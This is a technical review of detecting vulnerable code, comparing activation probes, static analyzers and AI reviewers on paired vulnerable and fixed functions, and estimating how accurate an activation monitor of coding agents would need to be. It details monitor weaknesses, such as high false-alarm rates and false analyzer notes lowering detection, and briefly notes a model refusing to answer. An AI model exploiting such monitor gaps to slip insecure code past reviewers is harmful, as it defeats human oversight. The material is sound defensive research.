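Most datasets of vulnerable code come from commits that fixed a vulnerability, with each function labeled vulnerable before the commit and safe after it. If researchers compare vulnerable functions with unrelated safe ones, a detector can do well by learning which projects or subjects have the most vulnerabilities. Melo and colleagues note that trained detectors typically reach AUROCs of 0.8 to 0.95 on code that resembles their training data, but do much worse on other code.

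The vulnerable and fixed versions of a function share an author, a project and a purpose, so a detector can't use those features to tell the versions apart. It has to respond to the lines that the fix changed.

No detector could get every pair right, because some of the labels are wrong. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) cites a study in which 20% to 71% of the labels in such datasets were inaccurate. It also cites a manual inspection in which many functions were vulnerable only because of how other code called them, which nobody could tell from the function alone.

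A paired test doesn't measure how often a detector would flag ordinary safe code, since all the safe functions in it are repaired ones. The task is also easier if the detector only has to rank the two functions in each pair. Exactly one is supposed to be vulnerable, so the detector doesn't have to determine whether a vulnerability is present.

### Detectors that flag almost everything

The stricter kind of paired test, which Lbath and Amini also use for REVA, requires a detector to flag the vulnerable version and clear the fixed one. A detector can fail by flagging both, clearing both or getting them the wrong way round. Cichoń and Dmitruk counted all four outcomes for 68 language models, which they asked directly whether each function was vulnerable. The test used 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. Three of the models show why the details matter:

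| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.52 |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Coder got about the same share of pairs right, but GPT-5.2 had a much higher F1 score because it flagged far more functions. When half the functions in a test set are vulnerable, flagging every function gives an F1 score of 0.67, and GPT-5.2 did no better than that. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 scores correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both functions (0.86) but only weakly with the share it got right (0.16).

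Counting only the pairs a detector gets right can also mislead. A detector that ignores the code and flags each function with probability $p$ will get both functions right in $p(1-p)$ of the pairs and both wrong equally often. With $p = 0.5$, it will get both right in 25% of the pairs, a larger share than 65 of the 68 models get right, and both wrong in another 25%.

Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the percentage of pairs a model reverses from the percentage it gets right, so that guessing scores zero. The scores of 37 of the 68 models were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The subtraction can also change the models' ranking. Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, got 20.7% of pairs right, more than Claude Opus 4.8. But it reversed 11.2%, so its net score was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 15.8 for Claude.

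These results come from models' written answers, but probes have the same problem. A probe's threshold determines how much code it flags, so its F1 score on balanced data may depend more on the threshold than on how well the probe tells vulnerable code from fixed code.

### Earlier probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first studies to use activations to detect bugs. It took features from two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, selected those that differed most between buggy and repaired Java functions, and trained a simple classifier on them. The best F1 scores on three sets of functions were 0.89, 0.76 and 0.67. A detector that flagged every function would also score 0.67. The 0.89 was measured on only about 36 functions, because that set contained 90 pairs of buggy and repaired functions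 and the researchers kept a fifth of them for testing.

These were general bugs, not specifically vulnerabilities. In one, a function added an unnecessary slash to a database address. The researchers also warn that sparse autoencoders can produce features that look meaningful even from an untrained network, so their classifier may have relied on superficial patterns in the text.

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* reports accuracy, which is easier to interpret on balanced data. The best linear probes on three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder, from smallest to largest, classified 72%, 79% and 82% of functions correctly. When asked directly, the same models were correct 51%, 49% and 40% of the time. Each probe learned from only about 50 to 150 samples. However, the researchers chose the test samples at random within each type, so the training data may have included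 closely related code.

The probes in *LPASS*, by Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025), predicted how complex a piece of code was, though Wiryadi also cites the study as an example of probes that classify vulnerabilities. The researchers used the probes' results to decide how many layers they could cut from a model before training it to detect vulnerabilities. They removed 13 of Gemma's 18 layers with little or no loss of accuracy. The trained models, not the probes, achieved the study's headline accuracy of 86.9%.

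### Flaws the probe has never seen

Wiryadi's test is harder because it never splits a project's code between the training and test sets. It also includes types of flaws that were not in the training data, which a real monitor would also encounter.

Wiryadi trained one probe for each of five open-weight models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. The training data consisted of Python functions with four types of flaw: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, path traversal and command injection, in which a visitor's input runs as an operating-system command. The best probes used each activation's peak value across the function's tokens instead of its average, which makes sense because a flaw may occupy a single line of a long function.

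On 152 test functions with the same four types of flaw, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.85. With a threshold of 0.5, they classified 72% to 77% of the functions correctly. If their mistakes were split evenly between safe and vulnerable functions, they flagged about a quarter of the safe ones.

The main test used real, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in Python projects, none of them of the four types in the training data. Developers had fixed 147 of these by changing a single function. Wiryadi scored both versions of each one and counted how often the vulnerable version scored higher:

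| Reader model | AUROC, familiar types | Pairs ranked correctly, new types | Same model with its best prompt, new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.85 | 61.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.82 | 66.2% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.84 | 60.8% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 0.77 | 66.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 63.4% | 56.2% |

All five probes did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but each still ranked about a third or more of the pairs incorrectly. Devstral-Small had the lowest AUROC on familiar flaws and the highest score on new ones, while DeepSeek-Coder, the largest model, had the lowest score on new ones. These differences may be due to chance, because each percentage has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points.

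Another 87 of the new vulnerabilities had fixes that changed several functions. For these, Wiryadi matched each function with its fixed version and averaged the differences in score. Including them gave similar results, with 62% to 69% of all 234 vulnerabilities ranked correctly.

Only the two Qwen probes did much better on the types of flaw they were trained on. They ranked 76% and 80% correctly on 169 real vulnerabilities of the four training types, about ten points more than on the 234 of new types. For the other three models, the difference was three points or less. Those three probes seem to have learned something that applies across types of flaw, but it could be a property of vulnerable code or just of fixes.

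Wiryadi hasn't yet tested the probes on code that agents write. In preliminary runs, the probes did no better than chance on the types of flaw found mainly in C and C++. The cause could be the language, the types of flaw or a shortage of examples.

### Asking the model instead

A team that can run an open-weight model to read the code could simply ask it whether the code is vulnerable. Wiryadi tried this with the same five models and three kinds of prompt: a plain question, the question after a few worked examples, and a request to reason step by step before answering yes or no.

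The models' written answers rarely distinguished a vulnerable function from its fixed version. Depending on the model and prompt, the answer was the same for both versions in 72% to 97% of pairs, and it was "yes" for the vulnerable function and "no" for its fix in only 1% to 13%.

The probability a model gives to each answer contains more information than the answer itself. A model might give "yes" a probability of 70% for the vulnerable function and 65% for its fix, so it writes "yes" both times even though it correctly gives the vulnerable function the higher probability. Wiryadi used these probabilities to rank the pairs, and the last column of the table above shows the results.

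By this measure, every probe beat its own model under all three prompts, but sometimes by a small margin. The difference was statistically significant for three of the five models with the plain question, four with worked examples and one with step-by-step reasoning. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the probe beat the best prompt by only 3.4 percentage points. The evidence that a probe beats a good prompt is therefore weaker than the evidence that it beats a quick yes-or-no question.

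The probe clearly beat step-by-step reasoning only on DeepSeek-Coder, and that model behaved oddly. It sometimes refused to answer, and when asked the plain question, it ranked only 34% of pairs correctly, much worse than guessing. The low score may be because a fix often adds visible security code, which could make the function look more like an example of a security problem.

Cichoń and Dmitruk found a larger gap between probes and prompts on C and C++ code. They tested six open-weight models on the same 1,000 pairs as before. Probes ranked 81% to 82% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% to 57% for the models' written answers, counting ties as half, and 45% to 55% for the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They also tried an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to give written answers to questions about activations, which did no better than guessing.

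### Why ranking pairs is easier than judging one function

For new types of flaw, Wiryadi measured only whether the probe scored the vulnerable version higher than its fix. If the probe gave the vulnerable version 0.30 and the fix 0.25, that counted as a success, even though a monitor that flags code scoring above 0.5 would have missed the flaw. Wiryadi calls developing a detector with an absolute threshold the main step toward deployment.

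In a 2026 study by Melo and colleagues, linear probes put 87–88% of pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions in the right order, but their AUROC on single functions was at most 0.648. The researchers tested eight open-weight models with about 7 to 15 billion parameters on three datasets of C functions, each with between 423 and 4,101 pairs. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network did not improve results on single functions.

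An invented example with eight pairs shows how both results can be true. Each function gets a score from 0 to 100:

| Pair | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version | 22 | 32 | 42 | 52 | 62 | 72 | 82 | 75 |
| Fixed version | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

The detector ranks seven of the eight pairs correctly (87.5%), scoring the vulnerable version higher in every pair except H. The AUROC is calculated by comparing each vulnerable function with all eight fixed ones. The vulnerable function in pair A, with a score of 22, scores higher than only the fixed versions of A and B. The one in B scores higher than three fixed versions, and so on. In total, the vulnerable function scores higher in 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 7 = 42 of the 64 comparisons, which gives an AUROC of about 0.66.

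If the monitor flags every score above 50, it catches five of the eight vulnerable functions but also flags three of the eight fixed ones. It labels both versions correctly only in pairs D and E. The monitor would need a threshold of at least 80 to avoid all false alarms, and it would then catch only one vulnerable function, the one in pair G.

Fixing a function usually lowers its score by 12 points, but functions start from very different scores. You therefore can't tell from a single score whether a function is the vulnerable version or the fixed one.

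In real models, the starting level probably depends mostly on what the code does. Probes in the same study were much better at telling apart two types of vulnerable code, such as buffer overflows and SQL injections, with a median AUROC of 0.877. The difference between a vulnerable function and its fix was usually small by comparison.

Melo and colleagues suggest that the vulnerability direction would be useful for deciding which code to review first. When the reviewer is sorting unrelated functions, each function must be compared with all the others, so the relevant figure is the AUROC of about 0.65, not the 87–88%.

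The paper also suggests applying the direction to proposed changes. A monitor could compare the old and new versions of a function and raise an alarm if the score moved toward the vulnerable end. This is more promising, but it wouldn't work for new functions, which have no earlier version. Every pair in the study also contained a security fix, so nobody knows how far the score moves when a programmer adds a feature or tidies up the code. If those changes often move it by more than the 12 points in the example above, they would hide the effect of a vulnerability.

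Research on harmful requests to chatbots also shows that a threshold can transfer badly to new data. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) trained classifiers on paired prompts and set the threshold to catch 95% of the harmful prompts in its own collection.

At that setting, the classifiers in *The Entanglement Wall* wrongly blocked 80% to 100% of the prompts in XSTest, a test of whether a system refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.

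### Do probes just notice that fixes add code?

Pairing vulnerable code with its fixed version removes differences in project and subject, but it introduces a new cue: whatever security fixes have in common. Many fixes add a check, and in Cichoń and Dmitruk's dataset the fixed version was longer in 87.5% of pairs. Always picking the shorter function as the vulnerable one would therefore be right for 87.5% of pairs, though the paper elsewhere gives 91% for this rule. Either figure is better than the probes, which ranked 76% to 83% of pairs correctly across 67 models.

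But the probes detected more than differences in length. On 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%, the median probe ranked 78% correctly, compared with 64% for a simple classifier based on how often each word and symbol appears. This is the study's best evidence that activations contain useful information that simpler methods can't easily get from the text.

The probes' median fell to 55%, close to guessing, on the 125 pairs in which the fix had removed code. The probes had apparently learned to score a function higher when it lacked the kind of code that fixes add.

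That can be useful, because a missing check is often what makes a function vulnerable. But such a probe might overlook flaws caused by something that shouldn't be there, such as a hardcoded password. It might also flag harmless functions that don't need a check. The fix for `find_account` adds no check and barely changes the function's length, so it would be a good test of whether a probe has learned more than these cues.

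The result may be partly due to the training data, in which most fixes added code. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't train a probe only on length-matched pairs, which might have forced it to learn something other than length. They also didn't try a probe on an untrained network, which would show how much of the signal comes from the text itself. Probe accuracy was nearly the same across models whose own answers varied widely, so the probes may rely on fairly basic properties of code that even a weak model represents.

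Melo and colleagues only partly checked for the effect of length. After they removed that effect from the activations, the peak AUROC for single functions stayed between 0.64 and 0.66. They also recalculated the vulnerability direction this way, but they give no corrected figure for the 87–88% of pairs, where a correction matters most. In their main dataset, the vulnerable functions were 20% longer on average, whereas Cichoń and Dmitruk's data would suggest the opposite. The datasets may differ, or a few fixes may have deleted a lot of code while most added a little.

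They also found that a direction learned from one family of flaws, such as memory errors, ranked an average of 83.9% of pairs from other families correctly. This could be because models represent vulnerability as a general concept, or because programmers fix many kinds of flaws by adding similar code. Transfer was weaker for injection flaws, at 70–75%, which slightly favors the second explanation, since the fix for an injection flaw often rewrites a line instead of adding a check.

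Wiryadi compared the probes with guessing and with prompts, but not with a length rule or a word count. The missing comparisons matter because *False Sense of Security* (2026) found that simple methods based on short sequences of words detected malicious prompts about as well as probes, which had learned trigger words and typical phrasing instead of harmfulness.

A direct test would compare a probe's scores for functions before and after harmless changes, such as reorganizing code without altering what it does. If the scores also fell after most of those changes, the probe would be detecting edits rather than vulnerabilities. Melo and colleagues say such data are scarce for C. The closest dataset they mention contains 16 C++ examples.

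## What happens when probes, static analyzers and AI reviewers judge the same code?

On the PrimeVul set of C and C++ functions, a probe labeled about 60% correctly. AI agents running on the same models labeled 52% to 59% correctly, and three static analyzers did barely better than guessing. A stronger model working as an agent later reached about 70% on a sample of the same set, and also named the faulty line and gave a reason. The test is unusually hard for static analyzers, and people probably wrote most of the code in it.

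### The test set

Earlier collections of vulnerable functions had many wrong labels and duplicates, and some code appeared in both the training and test data. Researchers built PrimeVul to fix these problems. According to *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026), the full set has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones, so about 3% of its functions are vulnerable.

The comparisons below use only PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. Lbath and Amini trained REVA's probe on 3,789 pairs, used 480 more to check their design choices, and tested the finished detector on 435. PrimeVul splits its data by date, so the test code is newer than the training code.

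Half the functions in a paired test are vulnerable, so accuracy depends only on the detection rate $D$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{D + (1 - F)}{2}$$

An accuracy of 60% therefore means that a detector flags vulnerable functions 20 percentage points more often than fixed ones. This difference equals the net score that Cichoń and Dmitruk use (pairs labeled correctly minus pairs reversed), which lets readers compare studies that report different measures.

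### What REVA's probe reads

The median prompt to REVA's language model has 3,840 tokens, and only 601 of them are the function itself. The rest is context, including the calling code, Semgrep's warnings and related code from the same file. AI agents write the threat model, a description of how an attacker might reach the code, once per project after going through all of its files.

REVA's probe learns how much weight to give each token. When Lbath and Amini replaced these learned weights with a plain average, accuracy on their validation pairs fell by 4.2 points.

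The probe is trained to label each function correctly and to score each vulnerable function above its fixed version. In the test, it scores every function separately, as it would have to with new code.

### Accuracy, time and cost

Lbath and Amini compared REVA with two agentic detectors, which call a language model several times for each verdict. One, from *VulTriage* (2026), expands the prompt with descriptions of flaw types and a written summary of how data and control move through the function. The other, VulAgent, has several agents propose possible flaws and check them against the project's code.

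All three detectors ran on the same open-weight models. The detection rates below follow from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates:

| Detector and model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged | Accuracy | Seconds per function | Cost per 1,000 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVA, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 59% | 41% | 58.9% | 0.93 | $0.90 |
| REVA, Qwen3.8-27B | 60% | 41% | 59.5% | 0.88 | $0.90 |
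| REVA, GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 40% | 60.0% | 1.33 | $1.30 |
| VulTriage, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 83% | 76% | 53.6% | 108 | $9.40 |
| VulTriage, Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 75% | 53.9% | 564 | $61.40 |
| VulTriage, GLM-5.3-Flash | 64% | 46% | 59.2% | 362 | $13.30 |
| VulAgent, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 69% | 64% | 52.2% | 785 | $62.60 |
| VulAgent, Qwen3.8-27B | 41% | 32% | 54.5% | 5,614 | $306.90 |
| VulAgent, GLM-5.3-Flash | 25% | 20% | 52.8% | 3,495 | $97.80 |

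Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder had accuracies between 50.8% and 51.3%.

REVA's best version flagged about 261 of the 435 vulnerable functions and 174 of the 435 fixed ones. It gave the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function the same label in about three-quarters of the pairs. Although REVA outperformed the other detectors, all of them were weak, and REVA's false-alarm rate of 40% would be far too high for most uses.

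On GLM-5.3-Flash, REVA and VulTriage differed by only 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. REVA was clearly ahead on the other two models. VulTriage's developers reported 63.6% with GPT-4o, but Lbath and Amini couldn't reproduce that figure. VulAgent's low flag rates may partly reflect failures, since a function counted as safe if the detector ran out of room before giving a verdict.

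REVA's advantage is much larger in speed than in accuracy. The agents' times are somewhat inflated because many requests ran at once, but the agents also processed 3 to 70 times as many tokens. REVA's costs appear to cover only the rented processor, at $3.50 an hour, not the agents that write the threat model. A team might be able to skip writing the threat model, since removing context drawn from the rest of the project lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on the validation pairs, which could be chance.

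### Why the analyzers did no better than guessing

A security fix often leaves the dangerous line unchanged. For example, a C program may use `memcpy` to copy data into a block of memory without checking that the data fits. The usual fix adds a check above that line, so a rule that looks for risky uses of `memcpy` may give the same warning before and after the fix.

*SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) identified the exploitable statements in 200 of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions and compared them with the fixes. In 113 of the functions (56%), the fix changed none of the exploitable statements, and 58 of the fixes only inserted code.

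Tang and colleagues found the same weakness when they ran Semgrep on the files that security fixes had changed. It flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the fixed ones.

An analyzer with an accuracy near 50% could still be useful. A tool that flagged 2% of the vulnerable functions and none of the fixed ones would have an accuracy of 51%, and all its alarms would be correct. A tool that flagged 50% of the vulnerable functions and 48% of the fixed ones would also score 51%, but its alarms would be almost no use to a developer. Lbath and Amini give only the accuracy, so it isn't clear which of these tools the three analyzers resemble.

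The types of flaw in Pinzger and colleagues' sample also put analyzers at a disadvantage. The most common was reading or writing outside a block of memory, but analyzers do best on injection flaws, which are more typical of web applications. CodeQL, which can follow data through a whole program, wasn't among the three tools.

The probe also had the advantage of training on thousands of PrimeVul pairs, while the analyzers used general rules that nobody had adjusted to this data. When REVA's best version gave the two functions in a pair different labels, it was right about nine times in ten. Lbath and Amini argue from this that the probe responds to the vulnerability itself. But a probe that had only learned to detect added checks would show the same pattern, and no published test of REVA has used pairs of equal length to rule this out.

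When REVA's prompt contained only the function, without Semgrep's warnings, accuracy on the validation pairs fell by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The probe evidently gets most of its information from the function rather than from the warnings.

None of this shows how the detectors would compare on code from AI agents. PrimeVul has no code labeled as AI-written, and about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Pinzger and colleagues' sample became public in 2021 or 2022, before coding agents were widely used.

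### Can activations contain information that the text doesn't?

Gao gives a short proof that activations contain no information beyond the text and the model that produced them. Let $O$ be everything the model reads, $A$ its activations, and $Y$ whether the code is vulnerable. The model computes its activations from the text by fixed arithmetic, so $A = f_\theta(O)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Anyone with the text and the model can calculate $A$, and therefore

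$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much information $A$ adds about $Y$ once $O$ is known. The best possible detector working from the text would therefore make no more mistakes than the best possible one working from the activations.

Activations can still help because real detectors are far from the best possible, and the same information can be easier to use in another form. A phone book sorted by number contains the same entries as one sorted by name, but makes it much easier to find out who called. REVA's results fit this explanation. When Lbath and Amini asked the same models to answer yes or no to the same prompt, the models were 7.4 to 8.7 points less accurate than the probe, and close to guessing.

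The proof implies that a probe on a reader model can't detect a flaw that depends on code outside the prompt, unless the model knows the project from its training. This could affect most functions. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), the manual inspection that Cichoń and Dmitruk cite, found that a function alone is almost never enough to decide whether it is vulnerable. Many of the safe functions would have been vulnerable with a different caller.

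A probe on the writer model may have an advantage here because the agent has also read the request and other files. But a reviewer with the agent's full record would have the same information, so this advantage isn't unique to activations.

Gao also argues that a fair test of activations needs a strong competitor that works from the same text. REVA's competitors had no training on PrimeVul. Pinzger and colleagues mention ReVD, a language model fine-tuned to reason about vulnerabilities, which has a net score of 16.1 points on PrimeVul, compared with 17.7 to 20.0 for REVA. The conditions may have differed, but the gap is small enough that training may explain much of REVA's lead over the agentic detectors.

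### A stronger model as the reviewer

Pinzger and colleagues' own detector, SBVUL, shows how much the choice of model matters. One agent reads the function, searches the rest of the project and lists statements that an attacker might exploit. A second agent investigates each statement and confirms it, rules it out or marks it uncertain. SBVUL flags a function if the second agent confirms at least one statement.

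The researchers tested four models on 200 of PrimeVul's 435 test pairs:

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 23% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 59% | 37% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84% | 61% | 62% |
| Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 94% | 54% | 70% |

Qwen3.8-27B is also one of the models REVA uses, and it was about as accurate with REVA as with SBVUL. SBVUL took almost five minutes per function, while REVA took less than a second. A probe on a small model may therefore judge code about as accurately as an agent using the same model, and much faster.

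A team that can pay for a stronger model gets better results from an agent. Opus 5.5 at medium effort reached 68% accuracy in under a minute per function. Nobody outside Anthropic can run a probe on Opus 5.5, so it isn't known whether a probe would also do better on a model that strong. REVA's accuracy varied by only 1.1 points across its three models, which is some reason to doubt that it would.

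Opus 5.5 labeled both versions correctly in 42% of pairs. When Cichoń and Dmitruk asked seven earlier models directly about 200 PrimeVul pairs, the models got 7% to 18% right, and Opus 4.8 got 9%. The improvement probably comes partly from the newer model and partly from access to the rest of the project. Some could also come from memorization, since most of these vulnerabilities were public before the models' training ended, but Pinzger and colleagues doubt that the models simply memorized the fixes, because the models flagged so many of the fixed functions.

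AI laboratories also develop their own security reviewers. These results only roughly indicate how accurate those products are, because Pinzger and colleagues used their own instructions with Anthropic's models and let the agents only read and search files. An agent that can also run the program could test a suspected flaw by attempting the attack, which should remove many false alarms.

### A comparison on AI-written code

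The closest comparison on AI-written code comes from Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*. It includes static analyzers and an AI reviewer, but uses a method based on the probabilities a model gives to each token instead of an activation probe.

The method has a model read a finished program and reproduce it under two instructions, one to fix security problems and one to improve style. For each token $t$, it calculates

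$$d_t = \log p_{\text{style}}(t) - \log p_{\text{security}}(t)$$

A high $d_t$ means that the security reviewer gave the token a much lower probability than the style reviewer did. One program calculated the answer to a user's math problem with Python's `eval`, which will run any code it receives. After the word `eval`, the style reviewer gave the program's next token a probability of 51%. The security reviewer gave it less than 1%, because it assigned more probability to code that would read the input safely. That makes $d_t$ at least 3.9. A program's score is the total for its most suspicious statement.

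Rahman and colleagues compared the detectors on 3,506 working programs, using security tests to determine which ones were vulnerable. They set the false-alarm rate to 12%, which was the rate of the static analyzers:

| Detector | Vulnerable programs flagged |
|---|---|
| Four static analyzers together | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked to name vulnerable lines | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, probability of answering "yes" | 27% |
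| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, comparison of two reviews | 32% |
| Comparison of two reviews plus analyzers | 37% |

An older open-weight model did better here than a much stronger one, apparently because of how the researchers extracted its judgment. This supports the idea that a model's internal information can be more useful than its written answer. The last row also suggests that analyzers find some flaws the other method misses.

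The best combination missed 63% of the vulnerable programs. Some of those misses were probably unavoidable, because some security tests enforced limits that weren't in the request. Most of the tasks were in Python, and small open-weight models wrote most of the programs, so the results may not carry over to the agents companies use now.

In a smaller test, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compared a language model with Semgrep on four WordPress plugins, each with a known vulnerability. Semgrep reported 19 issues but none of the four vulnerabilities, while the language model found three, though not on every attempt. The researchers used Semgrep's free rules and say better ones might find more.

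### What each detector can tell a developer

Accuracy is only part of a detector's value, because someone has to act on the alarm:

| | Static analyzer | Probe on a reader model | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in other files | Only with slower, global analysis | Only what the prompt contains | Can open files as needed |
| The developer's request | Not used | Only if the prompt contains it | Only if the prompt contains it |
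| Line at fault | Yes | No, in the basic version | Yes |
| Reason | Explanation of the rule | None | Explanation of the particular flaw |
| Same result every time | Usually | Yes, with the same model and settings | Not guaranteed |

REVA's probe gives some tokens more weight than others, so its weights might help locate the suspicious line, but Lbath and Amini don't test this.

An AI reviewer's explanations can be wrong. In 146 of the 200 vulnerable functions, Opus 5.5 identified an exploitable statement and gave an explanation that a second model accepted as correct. It flagged another 41 functions for some other reason or at the wrong line, so a developer would still have to search for the flaw. It also marked 281 statements in the fixed functions as exploitable. A few of these may be real, unreported flaws, but most are probably false alarms, and a developer would have to read and reject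 the explanation for each one.

Access to the whole project seems to help with flaws that depend on what a program is supposed to allow. Seven of the vulnerable functions had problems with permissions or logins, and Opus 5.5 correctly explained six of them at medium effort. Such flaws are hard to catch with a general rule because the rule doesn't specify which users should have access. But Opus 5.5 found at most one of the five flaws where a program failed to limit or release a resource such as memory.

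### Language models that filter analyzer warnings

Language models do much better when an analyzer gives them a specific warning to check. In Du and colleagues' study at Tencent, the LLM4PFA method judged 93% to 94% of warnings correctly. LLM4PFA collects the conditions that must hold for the program to follow the reported path, and the model checks whether they can all be true at once.

That accuracy isn't comparable with the 60% to 70% on PrimeVul. About 76% of the Tencent warnings were false, so a detector that rejected every warning would also be about 76% accurate, and one older detector, LineVul, did reject them all. The true and false warnings also came from different pieces of code, which makes them easier to tell apart than two versions of one function. Still, checking whether a program can follow one particular path is a narrower task than checking whether a function contains any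 flaw.

The model's mistakes depend on how it is prompted. When Du and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to reason step by step, it kept 94% of the real bugs but removed only 25% of the false warnings. When they gave it a few worked examples instead, it kept 74% of the real bugs and removed 72% of the false warnings. LLM4PFA did better on both measures than the prompt with worked examples.

A filter can only remove warnings, so it can't recover flaws that the analyzer missed. The Tencent study covered only three types of bug, and not all of those bugs are security flaws. Analyzers already find a large share of injection flaws, so adding a filter could make them quite accurate for that type. It would help much less with the many flaws that no rule detects.

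Combining tools can also make an AI reviewer worse. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models functions from PrimeVul along with analyzer notes, some of them deliberately false. Accurate notes raised accuracy by only about two points. Falsely telling the models that a missing safety check was present lowered their detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points, but falsely telling them that a check was missing did no significant harm, because they tended to look for the check and find it.

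This seems to conflict with the finding that coding agents often change their code in response to false warnings, but the tasks were different. Liu and Gao's models only had to give a verdict, and the false claim was easy to disprove because the check was visible in the function.

Having the model verify each note in a separate step recovered 12 points of accuracy when the notes gave false assurances. A second model gained half as much, which could have been chance. A team might also pass an activation probe's score to an AI reviewer. A low score on a vulnerable function could then act as another false assurance, though nobody has tested this. Because the score comes without a reason, the reviewer would have no specific claim to check.

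## How accurate would an activation monitor have to be to be useful?

For half of a monitor's alarms to be correct, it can flag at most one in 165 safe changes, assuming that 1% of an agent's changes are insecure and the monitor catches 60% of those. REVA's probe flagged 40% of the safe functions in its test, about 66 times that limit. A monitor can flag more safe changes and still be useful where insecure code is more common, or where an alarm only starts a quick automatic check.

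### From error rates to precision

Let $b$ be the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Out of $N$ changes, $bN$ are vulnerable, and the monitor flags $d \cdot bN$ of them. The other $(1-b)N$ are safe, and it flags $f \cdot (1-b)N$ of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

REVA's best single-model result implies $d = 0.60$ and $f = 0.40$. The table applies those rates to 1,000 changes at the three base rates estimated earlier for routine changes, security-sensitive changes and tasks where a particular mistake is easy to make:

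| Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Vulnerable share of unflagged changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 396 | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 60 | 360 | 14% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 300 | 200 | 60% | 40% |

Writing the formula in terms of odds makes the problem easier to see:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{d}{f} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

An alarm multiplies the odds that a change is vulnerable by $d/f$, which for REVA is 1.5. At a 1% base rate, an alarm raises the risk only to about 1.5%, so the developer learns little from it. The lack of an alarm isn't very informative either, since it lowers the risk only to 0.7%.

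REVA's false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary code, because the safe functions in its test were repaired versions of vulnerable ones, but it would have to be much lower for REVA to be useful. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 28.5% of the safe functions in a PrimeVul test set. If 1% of functions were vulnerable, only 3.4% of the alarms from a detector with that false-alarm rate would be correct, even if it caught every vulnerable function.

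### How low the false-alarm rate must be

The formula also gives the highest false-alarm rate that still achieves a chosen precision $p$:

$$f \le \frac{d\,b\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-b)}$$

With a detection rate of 60%, the limits are:

| Base rate | Half of alarms correct | Nine in ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.61% | 0.067% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 0.74% |
| 50% | 60% | 6.7% |

The last column corresponds to Google's limit for warnings in code review. REVA would meet only the easier of the two standards, and only at the 50% base rate.

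Catching more flaws would help much less than raising fewer false alarms. If the monitor caught every vulnerable change instead of 60%, the first limit in the table would rise only from 0.61% to 1.01%.

A team could also run the monitor only where flaws are common. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided PrimeVul's training functions into five groups by length. Only 0.27% of the shortest functions were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest. For half of its alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag no more than 0.16% of the safe functions in the shortest group, but up to 6.2% in the longest. PrimeVul is built around security fixes, so these shares may differ in an agent's code. A team that skipped short functions would also miss flaws like the one in `find_account`.

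*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the same arithmetic to programs that watch computer systems for break-ins. Its example is a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even if a detector flagged every intrusion record and only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

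People tend to overlook this because they judge a test by its error rates and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In Axelsson's other example, a medical test is right 99% of the time and the disease affects one person in 10,000, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

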